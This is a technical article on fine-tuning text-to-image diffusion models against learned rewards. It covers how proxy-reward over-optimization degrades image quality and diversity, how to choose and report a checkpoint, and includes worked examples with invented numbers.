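Kang and colleagues plotted prompt match and diversity against training reward over each full run, so the curves for DDPO, DRaFT and ReFL include early checkpoints. In the runs that trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, SQDF had the best prompt match and diversity at equal reward. In the runs on the LAION predictor, DRaFT and ReFL reached high scores, but their prompt match and diversity fell sharply. Adding KL penalties at various weights to DDPO and DRaFT did not generally close the gap with SQDF.

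In a separate experiment, each method could query the LAION predictor only a limited number of times and otherwise trained on a learned approximation of it. SEIKO, a penalized method that backpropagates the reward, reached a LAION score of 7.80, but its ImageReward score was −1.69 and its DreamSim diversity was 0.24. The corresponding SQDF model reached a LAION score of 7.87, with an ImageReward score of 1.14 and a diversity of 0.53. Because the LAION scores are nearly equal, the choice of checkpoint can't easily explain such large gaps in ImageReward and diversity.

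These results are strong, but all the quality measures are automatic scorers. The team also had to build its own versions of DRaFT and ReFL on AlignProp's code, and better-tuned versions might do better. SQDF is also slow. At 62 seconds per update on two consumer GPUs, 2,000 updates of aesthetic training take about 34 hours.

### A wider window, and still a choice

GARDO's results show that a better training method doesn't make it safe to train indefinitely. Between steps 600 and 1,400 on text rendering, its reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while PickScore, HPSv3 and diversity fell. The decline was small, and far smaller than plain GRPO's over 600 steps, but a developer still has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss.

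SQDF's components involve similar trade-offs between score and diversity. Removing the network that predicts finished images lowered the LAION score from 7.87 to 7.10 and raised DreamSim diversity from 0.58 to 0.62. Stopping earlier would probably have had much the same effect.

The ideal solution under a KL penalty is a fixed distribution that balances closeness to the base model against reward, so with the right penalty weight, training could in principle run safely until it converged. But finding that weight requires judging the images it leads to, and real runs may not converge to the ideal solution. Passaro and colleagues conclude that, beyond a certain strength, a KL penalty slows training, limits the reward or makes training unstable.

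All three methods therefore appear to widen the stopping window without removing the need to find it. A wider window makes a checkpoint chosen with noisy scores or a few dozen human judgements more likely to be good. Someone with a finished LoRA run can get part of this benefit without retraining by scaling a few late checkpoints and judging them alongside the unscaled ones.

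## Choosing a checkpoint from one run and reporting the choice

Stopping rules often disagree about the same run. The numbers in the following example are invented. A developer fine-tunes a generator by reward backpropagation and evaluates six checkpoints, counting the base model as update 0. The second scorer isn't used in training, and its average has a standard error of 0.001 at each checkpoint. Diversity is relative to the base model's. For the last column, a reviewer checked 200 images per checkpoint for visible artifacts.

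| Update | Proxy reward | Second scorer | Diversity | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 0.205 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.209 | 0.96 | 8% |
| 20 | 6.9 | 0.212 | 0.88 | 10% |
| 30 | 7.4 | 0.211 | 0.74 | 15% |
| 40 | 7.9 | 0.206 | 0.52 | 31% |
| 60 | 8.6 | 0.195 | 0.18 | 70% |

### What each rule would keep

A developer who looked only at the proxy reward would keep update 60, the worst checkpoint by every other measure. Real runs can go wrong in the same way. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that during GRPO training on HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from around step 160.

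A budget of 40 updates means keeping update 40. Suppose the budget comes from a pilot run at half the learning rate, where the images were still good at update 40. The new run gets equally far by about update 20, so the budget is twice as long as it should be. At update 40, nearly a third of the images have artifacts, and the model's scores from the second scorer are indistinguishable from the base model's.

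The second scorer's score is highest at update 20, but update 30 is only 0.001 lower. With separate images for each checkpoint, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0014. Using the same prompts and starting noise might reduce it to 0.0006, which is still too large to tell the two checkpoints apart. Updates 0, 40 and 60 are clearly worse on this scorer, each at least four standard errors of the difference below the peak.

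With a diversity floor of 0.8, the latest acceptable checkpoint is the one at update 20. If diversity fell steadily between updates 20 and 30, it dropped below 0.8 at about update 26, so a checkpoint at update 25 might also have qualified. This floor would be too strict for some tasks, such as GenEval.

The artifact counts can't separate updates 20 and 30 either, because the gap of 5 percentage points is only about 1.5 standard errors. The jump from 15% at update 30 to 31% at update 40 is almost four standard errors.

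### The order in which to apply the rules

It makes sense to start with the rules that can exclude a badly damaged checkpoint and save human comparisons for the few that remain:

1. Use the step budget only to limit the length of the run.
2. Discard checkpoints that break a limit set in advance, such as a diversity floor or an artifact rate more than twice the base model's.
3. Among the rest, find the highest second score and keep every checkpoint that it doesn't clearly beat.
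4. Ask people to compare those checkpoints.
5. If people show no clear preference, keep the earliest.
6. Check that people prefer the chosen checkpoint to the base model.

The proxy reward has no role in this list. It is still useful during the run for confirming that training works at all.

With a firm diversity floor of 0.8, the second step leaves updates 0, 10 and 20. Update 20 has the highest second score, about two standard errors above update 10's, so the developer can go straight to the comparison with the base model. Without the floor, the artifact limit removes only updates 40 and 60, and people have to choose between 20 and 30.

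Comparing the chosen checkpoint with the base model matters because even the best fine-tuned checkpoint may be worse. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev for 150 updates and evaluated a checkpoint every 30 updates. For each of 1,000 prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose between the checkpoint's image and the base model's, seeing each pair in both orders. When PickScore was the only reward, the best of the five checkpoints won 46.1% of these comparisons. They evaluated no checkpoint before update 30, so we can't tell whether an earlier one was better than the base model.

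### Settling 20 against 30

If the diversity floor is only a rough preference, the developer needs to know how much image quality it costs. Suppose 200 people each see one pair of images from updates 20 and 30, made from the same prompt and noise, without knowing which is which. This is enough to have about an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference. Three possible results lead to different conclusions:

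| Wins for update 20 | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 of 200 | 53% to 67% | Keep 20, which has better images and more variety. |
| 100 of 200 | 43% to 57% | Keep 20, because the lost variety at 30 brought no clear gain. |
| 80 of 200 | 33% to 47% | Individual images are better at 30, so the choice depends on how much variety matters. |

Out of 200 judgements, a checkpoint needs at least 115 wins for a clear result. An even split doesn't prove that the checkpoints are equally good. If people preferred one of them 55% of the time, it would reach 115 wins only about a quarter of the time. With such a small difference, though, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

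The third result is the difficult one because people who see one image from each checkpoint can't notice that diversity has fallen from 0.88 to 0.74. If the product returns a single image per request, update 30 may be the better choice. If it shows four images for the user to choose from, the developer should repeat the comparison with grids of four. If the floor was a firm requirement, update 20 remains the choice, and the result shows what the developer gives up to meet it.

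Ban and colleagues gained little from averaging the weights of two checkpoints from the same run, using the LoRA matrices from updates 60 and 90. With their own preference model as one of the rewards, the averaged model won 64.4% of comparisons with the base model, while the run's best single checkpoint won 63.5%. With PickScore in its place, the averaged model won 56.1%, slightly less than the best single checkpoint's 57.1%. Averaging the best checkpoints of two runs with different rewards helped more.

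### If the second scorer shares the reward's flaw

Suppose the run is the same except that the second scorer now shares a flaw with the training reward. Its scores at the six checkpoints are 0.205, 0.208, 0.211, 0.213, 0.217 and 0.210, and the highest is at update 40.

The step budget and the second scorer now both select update 40, but their agreement is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the choice. The budget is wrong because the learning rate changed, and the scorer is wrong because, like the reward, it doesn't detect the damage.

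The diversity floor and the artifact limit still exclude update 40. Because the developer applies them first, the flawed scorer has little effect on the outcome. With the floor, update 20 has the highest second score of the three remaining checkpoints. If the developer drops the floor, updates 20 and 30 are 0.002 apart, or 1.4 standard errors, and both go to human comparison as before. If the developer had started with the second scorer and kept only its best checkpoint, that checkpoint would have failed the limits, leaving none to choose from.

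People can also catch the error, provided they compare the right checkpoints. Suppose they prefer a clean image from update 40 to the base model's 75% of the time, because of its stronger colours, but an image with artifacts only 20% of the time. Update 40 then wins

0.69 × 75% + 0.31 × 20% ≈ 58%

of comparisons with the base model and appears to be an improvement. If update 20 has slightly less appealing clean images, preferred 70% of the time, it still wins 0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 20% = 65%. A developer who compared only update 40 with the base model would never find this out, so the human comparison should include an earlier checkpoint as well.

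The diversity floor worked here because the images became more alike as they got worse. If they had stayed varied but gained extra fingers, only the artifact count and the human comparison would have revealed the flaw. If an automatic judge with the same weakness had counted the artifacts, only the human comparison would have revealed it. Adding more scorers may not solve this, since Hong and colleagues found that even training on several rewards together only partly prevented reward hacking.

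### What to report

Readers can't judge a fine-tuned model's results without knowing how the developer chose the checkpoint. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes this argument about image classifiers that must work on kinds of pictures absent from their training data. Developers of such classifiers also lack validation data that matches the real goal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a training method incomplete unless it includes a way to choose the model.

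For the invented run, a report could contain the following:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule and when the developer fixed it | limits on diversity and artifacts, then the second scorer, then 200 human judgements, with the earliest checkpoint kept in a tie; written down before training |
| The saving interval | every 10 updates up to 40, then every 20 |
| Every signal the developer looked at | proxy reward, second scorer, diversity, artifact counts and any images viewed informally |
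| Results at neighbouring checkpoints | all measurements at updates 10, 20 and 30 |
| Several seeds | the same rule applied to three runs, which selected updates 20, 20 and 30 |
| A final metric that played no part in the selection | one comparison with the base model, using new prompts and new reviewers |

The date matters because a developer who has seen the results can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding rule that favours the checkpoint they prefer. Bhatnagar preregistered the main decision rule, chose settings on 87 development prompts separate from the 398 test prompts, and labelled two additional checkpoints as exploratory. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) similarly compared six candidate checkpoints on 150 development examples, reported the results for all six, and fixed its choice before testing on 945 other examples.

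The list of signals should include those that didn't affect the decision and show which are related to the training reward. In their tables, Passaro and colleagues crossed out any result for a model that came from an image encoder used in that model's training reward, or from a closely related encoder, and counted it as neither a win nor a loss.

Results at neighbouring checkpoints show whether the chosen one belongs to a broad plateau or is an isolated peak that may be due to luck. They also let readers choose a checkpoint by a different rule. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommended reporting scores at several points in training for game-playing agents, partly so that others could compare methods over shorter runs. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) similarly compared methods for diffusion models at a LAION score of about 6 and at several higher scores. Its own method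 held up well at scores below 7 but deteriorated slightly later in training, which the comparison at 6 alone would not have shown.

If the developer trains with several seeds, they should repeat the whole selection for each run, since the best update may differ between runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their study three times, with new training settings, initial weights and data splits each time. Reporting only the best seed would overstate the result, just as picking the luckiest checkpoint does.

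Ban and colleagues' report shows why the final metric should be separate from the one used to select the checkpoint. One of their models won 64.2% of comparisons with the base model on the prompts used to select its checkpoint, but 56.3% on 791 prompts not used for training or selection. Luck in choosing the best of five checkpoints would explain only about 1.5 points of that drop. Ban and colleagues suggest that the new prompts were simpler and left less room for improvement.

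They also had a second judge, GPT-5.4, evaluate the selected checkpoints, and its results reversed one of the main comparisons. With the same training recipe, Gemini gave the version trained with their own preference model a 64.2% win rate against the base model, and the version trained with PickScore 58.1%. GPT-5.4 gave them 56.1% and 61.1%. The 95% intervals don't overlap for either judge, so random variation between prompts is an unlikely explanation. Using only one of these judges would have made it seem clearer than it was which reward was better.

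As a final check, they used the Arena leaderboard, where users compare images without knowing which model made them. The final model scored 69 points above the base model, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The report has two gaps, since they used only one seed and, for most runs, reported results only for the best checkpoint.

A developer can also test the selection rule on a pilot run by collecting many human judgements at every checkpoint and measuring how much worse the rule's choice is than the best checkpoint. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) made this kind of comparison for models that identify activities from phone sensors. With three training techniques combined, choosing checkpoints on the available validation data achieved only about 53% of the gain possible with the best checkpoint in one test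 setting and 26% in another.

### How two methods can swap places

Suppose people compare images from two training methods with the base model's, and these invented percentages are the true win rates:

| Update | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 56% |
| 40 | 66% | 60% |
| 60 | 58% | 63% |
| 80 | 45% | 61% |

A's developers use a good second scorer to choose update 40 for A, but run B for its standard 80 updates, and report that A wins, 66% to 61%. B's developers choose update 60 for B, but run A for 80 updates, and report that B wins, 63% to 45%. All four numbers are correct, and the ranking depends entirely on how each group stopped the other's method.

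A is ahead at update 40 and B at update 60, so giving both methods the same number of updates doesn't resolve the disagreement. A fairer comparison uses the same selection procedure for both, with the same signals and number of saved checkpoints. If that procedure finds each method's best checkpoint, A wins by 3 points. If it picks a checkpoint 20 updates too early or too late, equally often, A averages 60% and B 60.5%. A is better only for a developer who can choose checkpoints accurately, which a single pair of scores wouldn't show.

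*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) describes such a reversal in research on game-playing agents. An agent called CURL appeared to beat another called DER on a set of Atari games, but CURL's published scores came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum, while DER's came from the end of training. When DER was scored the same way as CURL, its scores were far better than CURL's published ones.

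The selection rule can change which method ranks higher, even when both methods use the same rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with a method called IRM on seven datasets. When they selected training settings on data similar to the training set, ordinary training had the higher average accuracy, 67.0% against 66.0%. When they selected on data from the test domain, IRM was ahead, 69.2% against 68.9%, almost entirely because of one artificial dataset of coloured digits. They recommend that researchers label any result that used test-domain data for selection. In image fine-tuning, this would apply to a checkpoint chosen with the same human judgements that the final results report.

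Small differences can also reverse by chance. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, trained small language models on mathematics problems and saved ten checkpoints per run. On a 50-question competition test, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 6.7% of the problems at the last checkpoint and 2.5% with the checkpoints chosen by training reward. Falcon3-1B solved 4.1% at the last checkpoint and 5.0% with those chosen by reward. The gaps are about two questions or fewer, and each average covers only three seeds, so neither ranking is reliable.
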